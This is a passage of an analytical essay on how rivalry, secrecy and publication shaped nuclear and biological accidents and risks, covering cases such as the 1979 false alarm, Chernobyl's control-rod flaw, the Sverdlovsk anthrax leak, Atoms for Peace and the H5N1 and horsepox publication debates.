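The 1959 Sandia study also warned that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a war. False alarms in warning systems created a similar danger. On 9 November 1979, data simulating an attack entered the live warning system, and computer screens at the North American air defence headquarters, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

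A false alarm like this does little harm if leaders can safely wait. But if they believe that an attack would destroy their missiles on the ground, they have less than half an hour to decide whether to launch them, and they need part of that time to check the warning. The same computer fault is therefore more dangerous between rivals who fear a first strike.

Haste can also lead governments to give up some central control. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Eisenhower allowed American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, in case they could not reach him. He knew that this made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

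### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them. He meant systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't quickly understand, which he called interactive complexity. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next so fast, and with so little slack, that nobody has time to intervene. Adding safety devices may not solve the problem, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

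Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, asked instead why some organisations that do hazardous work fail so rarely. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Their explanation, known as high-reliability theory, is that these organisations put safety first, have backups for people as well as equipment, train constantly and let junior staff act on their own judgement. On a carrier's flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor may halt a landing.

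The political scientist Scott Sagan compared high-reliability theory with Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear forces. These forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, so high-reliability theory should have fit them well. Sagan found a long series of near misses, which he thought Perrow's theory explained better.

His analysis of the 1968 crash near Thule, Greenland, shows how a precaution can create a new danger. Thule had a radar for detecting Soviet missiles, and Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling nearby so that the crew could report whether an attack or a breakdown had caused any loss of contact with the base. A cabin fire forced the crew to abandon one of these aircraft, which crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The bombs' high explosives detonated and scattered plutonium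 over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the radar station and one of its bombs had gone off, commanders in America would have lost contact with Thule and received signs of a nuclear explosion there, which is what they expected to see at the start of a Soviet attack.

La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never claimed any organisation could eliminate accidents, and had only tried to explain how some keep them very rare. The disagreement is hard to resolve because a near miss can support either side. The arming switch held at Goldsboro, and in 1979 officers caught the error within minutes. Both outcomes could reflect working defences or luck, and neither theory predicts a failure rate that would show which explanation is better.

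The two theories agree more closely about the effects of rivalry. Tight coupling is partly a choice, and states that fear a surprise attack choose it by keeping weapons armed and leaving only minutes for decisions. They also find it harder to put safety first. A Sandia history completed in 1987 conceded that nobody could claim to do everything possible for safety while the military kept fully assembled weapons ready for combat. In the mid-1970s, Sandia had identified four types of weapon that urgently needed attention because they might detonate in an accident. The Defense Department did not accept its recommendations in principle until 1979.

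### Did rivalry keep the peace?

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought that the benefits outweighed these dangers. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose. They can easily misjudge the cost of a conventional war, but no leader can miss what a few nuclear bombs would do to his cities, so even a small chance of retaliation should deter an attack. He concluded that two hostile states are safer when both have nuclear weapons, and that their gradual spread to more states would make war less likely.

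Sagan replied in a book he wrote with Waltz, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995). He said Waltz's argument requires that no state attacks while its rival is still building its first weapons, that both sides build forces able to survive a first strike, and that neither uses its weapons by accident. Sagan doubted that military organisations would reliably meet these conditions. Some American officers had favoured attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal grew. In his account, civilians also had to push a reluctant navy into building missile submarines, which became the safest part of the American deterrent. A new nuclear state under military rule might have no civilians able to push the armed forces in this way.

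Waltz answered that organisations make mistakes, but that fear of nuclear retaliation keeps those mistakes from becoming wars. The two later disagreed about the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons the year before. The conflict probably killed more than a thousand soldiers. Sagan thought it showed that nuclear-armed neighbours could still fight, while Waltz pointed out that the fighting stayed limited.

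Even if Waltz is right, his argument does not justify most of the weapons the superpowers built. By the mid-1980s the world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads. Waltz thought a modest force was enough to deter an attack if it could survive a first strike, and that trying to match a rival's numbers was pointless.

### What eighty years without nuclear war can show

Rivalry made nuclear accidents more likely, because it led to flights with nuclear weapons aboard and left less time to check warnings of attack. Its effect on the risk of war is much harder to judge. John Mueller, a political scientist, argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the victors' satisfaction with the result would have prevented another world war even without nuclear weapons. Nobody can rerun the period to test his claim. Isolating the effect of rivalry would also require a comparison with superpowers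 that had nuclear weapons but were partners, and no such case exists.

Even if deterrence made war rarer, it may have increased the expected number of deaths. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 2 per cent chance each year of a great war that killed 50 million people, or an average of one million deaths a year. If nuclear deterrence cut the chance to 0.2 per cent, but the war would kill one billion people, the average would rise to two million deaths a year.

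Under these invented figures, the chance of eighty years without a great war would be about 85 per cent with nuclear weapons and 20 per cent without them. The long peace would therefore be good evidence that the weapons prevented wars, even though having nuclear weapons would have doubled the expected number of deaths.

The result depends heavily on the size of the arsenals. If the rivals had kept their arsenals small enough that a nuclear war would have killed 100 million people instead of a billion, the average would be 200,000 deaths a year, a fifth of the figure without nuclear weapons. This assumes that small arsenals deter as well as large ones, as Waltz believed. If he was right, the arms race greatly increased the harm a war could do without making war much less likely.

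## How has secrecy contributed to nuclear and biological accidents?

Governments that fear a rival usually hide their most dangerous work from it, which often also hides the work from people who could prevent an accident or limit the harm. Workers may not know what they are handling or what went wrong at another plant. Outside experts can't object to a design they have never seen, and doctors may not know what their patients have breathed in.

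### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The Army wanted all knowledge of the bomb to stay at Los Alamos. According to *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave about thirty years later, senior staff at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb would work, and the workers under them did not know what they were making.

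Nobody suspected a danger when another physicist, Emilio Segrè, insisted on visiting the plant to find out why it kept getting its measurements of uranium-235 wrong. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to. He asked whether it might explode, which had not occurred to them.

The Army knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb required and that the plant would never hold that much, so it had assumed there was no risk. But water slows neutrons, the particles that carry a chain reaction from one atom to the next, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman recalled that a chain reaction in water needed perhaps a hundredth as much uranium. The radiation from such a reaction could have killed the people nearby, even without an atomic explosion.

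Feynman then toured the plant and found large stocks of boxes on both sides of the same wall. A worker who knew only that he should not pile up too many boxes in one room would have had no reason to look next door. The remedies were simply to space the boxes out and to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they couldn't follow rules they didn't understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain it. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The plant's engineers then learned to do the calculations themselves and began to redesign the plant.

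Feynman may have exaggerated the danger, and no accident took place, so nobody can say how likely one was. Still, the staff could not have guarded against a reaction they had never heard of.

### A known flaw in Soviet reactors

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used graphite to slow neutrons and water to carry away heat. Water also absorbs some neutrons, and steam absorbs fewer, so when more water boils, the reaction can speed up and boil still more. Engineers call this a positive void effect.

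To stop the reaction, operators lowered neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water sat below the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up before the absorbing part arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. If nearly all of them started at the top, the emergency stop could briefly increase the power.

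IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revision of the first report by the agency's advisers, shows that Soviet experts knew before the disaster that the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, had a flawed design. It includes a 1991 study by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel, but the ministry's own experts understood that the design was at fault and asked for a faster emergency shutdown system, which the RBMKs still lacked in 1986. Nobody told the people running the other plants the real causes of the 1975 accident.

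They did receive a new rule, which required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core or shut the reactor down. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that the reactor became more unstable, and its emergency stop less reliable, as more rods came out. Feynman had warned the colonel about this situation.

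In late 1983, start-up tests revealed the flaw in the rods at two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's fourth unit, which later exploded. The chief design engineer told all the RBMK plants that he planned to stop operators from fully raising more than 150 of the 211 rods. He never imposed the limit, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth unit had raised almost all the control rods before a test. A calculation made after the accident showed the equivalent of only eight rods in the core. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that worked out the figure needed 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency stop button, which sent the rods back down into the core. Three seconds later the power had risen from about 200 megawatts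 to more than 530 and was still rising fast. The IAEA's advisers thought the descending rods were probably a decisive factor in the accident, though they accepted that the exact cause might never be certain.

Secrecy was only part of the reason. The operators broke the 15-rod rule, and they changed the test plan on the spot when they could not reach the intended power. Some of the information also reached the plants in the letter about the rods, but nobody followed it up. Even the proposed limit was too weak, since it would have let operators go down to the equivalent of three to five rods. However, the Shteynberg commission thought that operators who understood the danger might have refused responsibility for protecting the reactor from it.

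### Reviewers who belonged to the ministry

Soviet regulations required a reactor's designers to list every way it broke the safety rules. The safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth units contained no such list, although the Shteynberg commission later found many violations. Three government bodies approved the report in 1975. One of them, the committee that supervised nuclear safety, belonged until 1984 to the ministry that was responsible for the reactor's design and also made the country's nuclear weapons. The committee's officials would have had to overrule their own ministry to reject the reactor.

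Outsiders had their first chance to examine the evidence at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. The Soviet delegation was more candid than many had expected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, the Soviet authorities seemed to recognise the void effect as a cause. But they did not disclose the flaw in the rods. When analysts abroad used the Soviet data to reconstruct the explosion, some found it hard to match the recorded power surge with the void effect alone, and suggested that the rods had also contributed. Soviet experts publicly acknowledged the flaw in 1987.

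The foreign analysts took only months to work out what the designers had known for over two years, although knowing that the reactor had exploded gave them a reason to keep looking. Independent reviewers with the same data in 1983 might have made the flaw much harder to forget.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Secrecy can also make an accident worse after it happens. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not publicly admit it until 1989. *Accident at Compound 19* (Durant, 2020) lists the explosion among several Soviet disasters that officials treated as state secrets. The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk is the best documented of these.

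Sverdlovsk, now called Yekaterinburg, was an industrial city of about a million people that was closed to foreigners. A military facility there, Compound 19, produced anthrax in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Anthrax is a bacterium that forms long-lived spores. People can catch it through the skin, by eating infected meat or by breathing in spores, which is the deadliest way. It does not spread from person to person.

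According to Durant, staff removed filters at the facility on 1 April 1979 and restarted production before replacing two of them. On the afternoon of 2 April, spores escaped into the air. The first people fell ill on 4 April, but doctors did not diagnose anthrax until 10 April. Officials from Moscow took charge two days later. The Soviet authorities blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated the medical records.

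People who inhale anthrax spores may not fall ill for weeks, and antibiotics work best when started early. A prompt warning to everyone downwind could therefore have saved lives, even after the first deaths. Officials began a public health campaign in mid-April, but residents who believed the danger came from meat, and had eaten none, had little reason to worry about a fever. It is less clear how much secrecy delayed diagnosis, because that depends on when the facility's commanders realised spores had escaped.

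### Thirteen years of dispute

In October 1979 a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands of people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts went back to satellite images from that spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The CIA at first thought the evidence was insufficient, but by 1980 it called it circumstantial yet compelling. The Soviet news agency TASS responded with an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

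The Americans were right about the source, but Durant's summary of their version also includes an explosion, between 200 and 2,000 deaths, and the suicide of the facility's commander. Their medical reasoning was wrong too. They believed inhaled anthrax killed people soon after exposure, so when deaths continued for nearly two months, they supposed the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the cloud.

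The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the case. He found no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the intelligence reports, which made him doubt their mostly second-hand sources. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called yellow rain, and Meselson had helped show the charge was unsubstantiated.

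In 1988 Soviet doctors brought autopsy data to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, with 64 deaths. Meselson found their explanation plausible and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it. He was a careful scientist, but the Soviet authorities had chosen much of the evidence he saw and would not let him visit the city.

The cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak came out only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at the military facility, and he said so publicly that May.

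Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed damage between the victims' lungs that is typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also interviewed families and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April. According to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk*, most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which was parallel to the north wind that had blown shortly before the outbreak.

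Bad meat could hardly have produced this pattern, because it would have been sold and eaten all over the city. The investigators also explained the late deaths. Studies from the 1950s, which the earlier debate had overlooked, showed that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms. A single release could therefore explain both the early and the late deaths, without assuming that the later victims had eaten bad meat.

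The number of deaths is still uncertain. Meselson's team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Wampler and Blanton give at least 68 deaths, and Durant gives the same minimum but thinks 105 is possible. A complete count would have required the records that the KGB took.

Experts also disagree about how much anthrax escaped. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, so the facility could have been doing the defensive research the convention allows. American weapons specialists thought the release must have involved pounds. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, a huge Soviet biological weapons organisation, supported them and described industrial production at Compound 19. The map of victims shows where the spores came from, but not what they were for.

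Nobody was held to account for the accident. The Soviet Union stopped making anthrax at Sverdlovsk and built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which was easier because it had admitted nothing. Russian officials have since gone back to denying the accident. In 1998 a general at the defence ministry said his computer analysis showed that sabotage meant to discredit the institute was a more likely explanation.

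### How much of this was Soviet rule?

Oak Ridge shows that a democracy can also create a hazard by keeping its workers ignorant. Soviet engineers were no less perceptive than Segrè and Feynman, since they raised the RBMK's faults in 1976 and again in 1983. But Los Alamos could threaten to refuse responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant, and the Army needed Los Alamos. No Soviet expert who worried about the RBMK seems to have had that kind of leverage.

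Some Soviet failures had little to do with secrecy. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American investigators published their findings, which were available to readers in Moscow. According to the IAEA, the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons, such as the need to train operators better and study past faults systematically.

Money also mattered. The RBMK's designers accepted a strong void effect to get more energy out of each load of fuel, and they designed the emergency system to keep the plant running where possible instead of shutting it down. Within six weeks of the Chernobyl accident, the authorities had announced the main technical remedies, including a requirement to keep most rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. That August they were still hiding the rod flaw from foreign experts. They were therefore able to correct the fault while keeping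 it secret, and could have done so three years earlier, but nobody could force them to.

Democracies have kept other governments' accidents secret too. The CIA had reports of the Mayak explosion long before 1977, when it released some of them in response to a freedom-of-information request. In the United States, a hidden report also benefited the polio vaccine maker Wyeth. Secrecy seems to leave people ignorant under either kind of government, but in a democracy, journalists, courts and rival institutions have more ways to end it. This interpretation is reasonable, but there are too few cases to measure an effect.

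### Accidents in open laboratories

Openness does not prevent accidents. Within a year of the end of the 2003 SARS epidemic, the virus had infected researchers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In the Singapore case, as at Oak Ridge, someone was handling a hazard he did not know about. A student was working on a sample of West Nile virus that also contained SARS. Nobody in the laboratory knew this, because of poor laboratory practice rather than secrecy.

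The infections in Singapore and Taipei did not spread to other people, unlike those in Beijing. Singapore brought in outside experts and published their findings, so laboratories elsewhere could check for the same mistakes.

In June 2014, a high-security laboratory at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to less protected laboratories, believing the bacteria were dead. The bacteria may still have been alive, so dozens of staff had to be treated as possibly exposed, though none fell ill. The CDC published an account within about a month, closed the laboratories involved and suspended shipments.

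That account also revealed that a CDC influenza laboratory had sent out a sample contaminated with a dangerous bird flu virus. The agency's senior managers did not hear about it until about six weeks after the recipients had reported the problem. An institution that is open with the public can still be slow to pass bad news from its staff to its senior managers.

These cases suggest that openness lets others respond sooner. The CDC explained its anthrax accident within weeks, whereas an explanation of the Sverdlovsk accident took thirteen years. The comparison somewhat favors the CDC, since nobody had died in its accident and it had much less to hide. The cases can't show whether open laboratories have fewer accidents than secret ones, because secret laboratories report so few of theirs.

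### A handicap for weapons makers

Secrecy makes weapons harder to build as well as more dangerous to work on. At Los Alamos, Feynman took over a group of young soldiers who ran calculating machines for the bomb's designers. The Army had not told them what the calculations were for, and they had solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and solved nine problems in three months. The explanation may not account for all of the improvement, because Feynman had also replaced a manager who had become distracted by the machines, and the group had begun to run several problems at once.

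Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, found that secrecy and compartmentalisation also slowed covert biological weapons programmes, including the Soviet one and smaller ones. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she argues that making such weapons depends on practical skills that people learn by working together and that written instructions can't fully replace. Those skills are harder to pass on when a programme separates its scientists for security or restricts whom they may talk to.

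The Soviet Union partly made up for this by employing many people. Durant puts Biopreparat's workforce at 40,000 to 60,000, with another 10,000 in the military's own programme. A terrorist group can't employ that many, so secrecy probably hampers it much more than it hampers a superpower.

This handicap makes accidents more likely, but it can also reduce the danger of misuse or war by slowing work on weapons. Knowing the physics that made Oak Ridge safer also helped its staff to produce uranium for the bomb, and the soldiers who learned what their numbers meant helped to finish it sooner. Telling the staff of a weapons programme more about their work may protect them and their neighbours while increasing the danger to the people the weapon is meant to be used against.

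## When has sharing knowledge or materials increased the danger?

Governments faced the Oak Ridge problem on a much larger scale when they began sharing nuclear technology with one another. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The resulting effort took its name from his speech, Atoms for Peace.

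A 1954 law allowed American companies and agencies to supply other countries with reactors, fuel and information. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists published much that their governments had kept secret, including some of the chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American nuclear centres also trained foreigners, including more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers over the next two decades. The American government hoped that countries receiving help would accept limits on how they used it, and it didn't want the Soviet Union to become their main supplier.

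### The plutonium in India's first bomb

Canada agreed in the mid-1950s to give India a research reactor, which started up in 1960. The United States supplied the reactor's heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons but absorbs very few of them. This allowed the reactor to run on natural uranium, some of which it turned into plutonium. India promised to use the reactor and the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections.

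In 1964 India opened a plant near Bombay to separate the plutonium. An American company had helped with the plans. On 18 May 1974, Indian scientists exploded a device containing plutonium from the Canadian reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. The description had some basis, because the United States had itself spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours.

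Foreign help let India build the device sooner, but India's motive came largely from its rivalry with China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. India might eventually have built the device alone. Its next large research reactor, an Indian design, didn't start up until 1985, although the government would presumably have moved faster without the Canadian reactor.

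### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether civilian nuclear help generally makes countries more likely to develop nuclear weapons. He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. He then compared countries that had received help with those that had not, allowing for other differences such as wealth and how often they were in military disputes. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a military threat. Even help that seems harmless, such as training scientists, appeared to raise the risk.

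Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which grew out of Eisenhower's proposal. Much of this help, such as teaching hospitals to treat cancer with radiation, has nothing to do with bombs, so Brown and Kaplow separated projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) from the rest. States that received fuel-cycle help were significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

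Neither study can fully rule out that governments already thinking about a bomb ask for civilian help to prepare. Brown and Kaplow's result is open to this objection because such governments would want fuel-cycle projects most. Researchers also disagree about which kinds of help matter. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), found that states were more likely to acquire weapons after receiving sensitive help, such as bomb designs or plants for making explosive material, but not after ordinary civilian help.

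In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely than others to pursue or acquire weapons. He accepts that such a programme makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but he thinks two political effects offset this. Other governments watch a country with power reactors more closely, so they are more likely to discover secret weapons work. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because it depends on foreign suppliers for fuel and parts. South Korea, for example, gave up its plan to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976, after the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors.

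Miller and Fuhrmann disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, because they counted different things. Miller studied power stations, while the agreements Fuhrmann counted also covered research reactors and training, the kind of help that led to India's test. Suppliers have much less leverage over a research reactor that runs on local uranium than over a power station, which needs a steady supply of fuel from abroad.

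Weapons programmes are also rare, so civilian help could greatly increase the danger even if Miller's word "rarely" is right. As an invented example, suppose that a country without such help has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of starting a programme, and that help multiplies this by five. Over thirty years, the chance would rise from about 3 per cent to about 14 per cent, but about six out of seven recipients would still not have tried to build a bomb.

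### What did nuclear secrecy achieve?

The American government gave up part of its secrecy about the bomb on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when it released an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Groves, who had enforced the project's secrecy, approved the Smyth Report partly so that thousands of former staff would know what they could and could not discuss. The report left out how the plutonium bomb worked, but it described the main ways of producing nuclear material and revealed that several had succeeded, so readers abroad knew which approaches were worth funding.

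Soviet spies had already obtained much of what Smyth left out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave them a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spying, two or three years later than it did. He thought the shortage of uranium affected the timing more than the spying did.

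An American experiment in the 1960s gives another reason to doubt that secrecy about designs was the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb. Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only published information. They produced a credible design in under three years. They did not have to obtain uranium or plutonium, which is the hardest part of building a bomb.

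Later leaks had very different results in different countries. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in enriching uranium. He took designs for centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate uranium-235, to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme. He then ran a network that sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan had thousands of engineers and spent years learning to make the machines work. Libya bought parts for thousands of centrifuges and received a bomb design, but had produced no significant amount of enriched uranium when it gave up its programme in 2003.

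Secrecy therefore delayed the spread of nuclear weapons, though perhaps by only a few years in the Soviet case. The difficulty of obtaining material and skilled people also did much to slow it. An opinion article published by the European Leadership Network makes a similar argument, citing the vast industrial capacity that nuclear weapons require. Altering pathogens doesn't require such industry, so secrecy might matter more for them than it did for nuclear weapons.

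### Hazardous facts and missing skills

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (2011) distinguishes hazardous data, such as the genetic sequence of a virus, from hazardous ideas, such as the mere fact that something is possible. After Hiroshima, for example, every foreign government knew that an atomic bomb would work.

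Just drawing attention to a danger can also increase it. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, an al-Qaeda leader wrote that his group became aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept warning that they were easy to make. The group had trouble making any, so its enemies may have exaggerated how easy it was.

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the kind of unwritten skill that was hard to pass on in covert biological weapons programmes. Even the United States has lost some of this knowledge. In the 2000s, American engineers refurbishing a nuclear warhead found that they could no longer make one of its materials, code-named Fogbank. Their predecessors had kept too few records and most had since left, so recovering the process took years, even with a national laboratory system and every surviving document.

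The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but none of its attempts at biological attack in the early 1990s is known to have killed anyone. But the need for tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained through practice, is a less reliable protection than the scarcity of uranium, because laboratories routinely turn difficult skills into kits and automated services that customers can use without learning them. Nobody can know in advance how far this will go.

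### Does publication help the attacker or the defender?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding by comparing how much publication would help attackers do harm with how much it would help others prevent it.

An attacker gains little from a paper if he could have made the discovery himself or if he can't understand or apply it. The paper most helps attackers between these extremes, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A defender, too, benefits only if he learns something new and can use it. A defence also has to exist, somebody has to find it, and it has to reach everyone who needs it without too great a burden.

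A simple formula, which is not in their paper, shows how these conditions combine. Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be the number of capable attackers without and with publication, and let $d_0$ and $d_1$ be the share of targets with a working defence. Publication reduces misuse if

$$a_1(1-d_1)<a_0(1-d_0)$$

Suppose publication doubles the number of attackers from 10 to 20. If none of the targets had a defence before, publication reduces the harm only if more than half of them then acquire one.

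A software flaw often passes this test. Programmers can usually write a correction within weeks, the correction removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically over the internet. Other people are quite likely to find the same flaw, so silence offers little protection. If 90 per cent of users install the correction, the product in the formula falls from 10 to 2. Publishing before the correction was ready would raise it to 20, so researchers usually warn the software's maker first and publish later.

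A new pathogen is much more likely to fail. Developing a vaccine can take years, and nobody has managed it for some viruses, such as HIV. A vaccine must then reach millions or billions of people, some of whom will refuse it. If publication protects only 10 per cent of people, the product rises from 10 to 18.

Sharing information about a pathogen may not increase the danger if the pathogen is already spreading. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus behind COVID-19 in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. Publication was very useful to defenders, and it gave attackers almost nothing because the virus was already infecting people.

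Shevlane and Dafoe think publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would also have failed the test, because it would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities without helping anyone build better shelters. They note in passing that nuclear weapons can also deter an attack, as Kenneth Waltz argued, but the test doesn't resolve that argument.

They reject the common defence of publication that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every scientist reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that each scientist instead ask what decision the whole field should follow. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a rule, but a scientist who stays silent alone may lose the credit without achieving anything.

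The test covers only deliberate misuse. Publication can also lead to accidents if less careful laboratories repeat a dangerous experiment, and it has benefits unrelated to security, such as better medicine. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about AI, where they tentatively expected publication to help attackers more often than in computer security. Whether publication helps attackers is a more pressing question when developers release a model's weights.

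### Bird flu that spreads through the air

The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the American government, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In 2011, Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

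In December 2011, an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the general findings and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. No such board had asked for this before. In January the researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments, which ended up lasting a year.

Fouchier and other supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds and poultry, so that they could prepare vaccines if a strain acquired those mutations naturally. Opponents such as Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, thought this benefit was small compared with the risk. Few countries with H5N1 could sequence viruses quickly, and no one knew whether a natural pandemic strain would have the same mutations.

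Experts at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details to the scientists and officials who needed them while keeping them from everybody else.

The American board met again in March to consider revised papers, which made clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that the meeting had been set up to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

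By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the case for release was weak in 2012. Defence meant better surveillance in places that lacked the equipment for it, and vaccine makers did not need every detail of the experiments. The danger of misuse was also limited, because few people had the skill to repeat the work. No known attack has used either paper, but biological attacks are so rare that this is little evidence of whether the board was right.

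By then, withholding the papers could have achieved only part of what its supporters wanted. Fouchier had described his results at a conference, so other virologists already knew what was possible. The altered viruses could also escape from the two laboratories that held them, whether or not the journals published the papers.

### Rebuilding an extinct virus

The horsepox dispute was more clearly connected to a known weapon, smallpox. Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, isn't known to cause serious disease in people and has probably died out in nature. A team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta re-created it from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American company that hoped to turn it into a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018.

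Evans argued that the world already knew a virus could be built from synthetic DNA, since scientists had made poliovirus that way in 2002. He thought governments had to accept that smallpox could return even if both official stocks were destroyed. The journal's committee on research with possible harmful uses agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, replied that the benefits were small because safer smallpox vaccines already existed and a natural sample of horsepox survived in an American government collection. Evans said the company could not have used that sample commercially. Critics worried most about the step from synthesizing poliovirus to synthesizing a far larger virus in the same family as smallpox. The paper showed that this could be done and described how.

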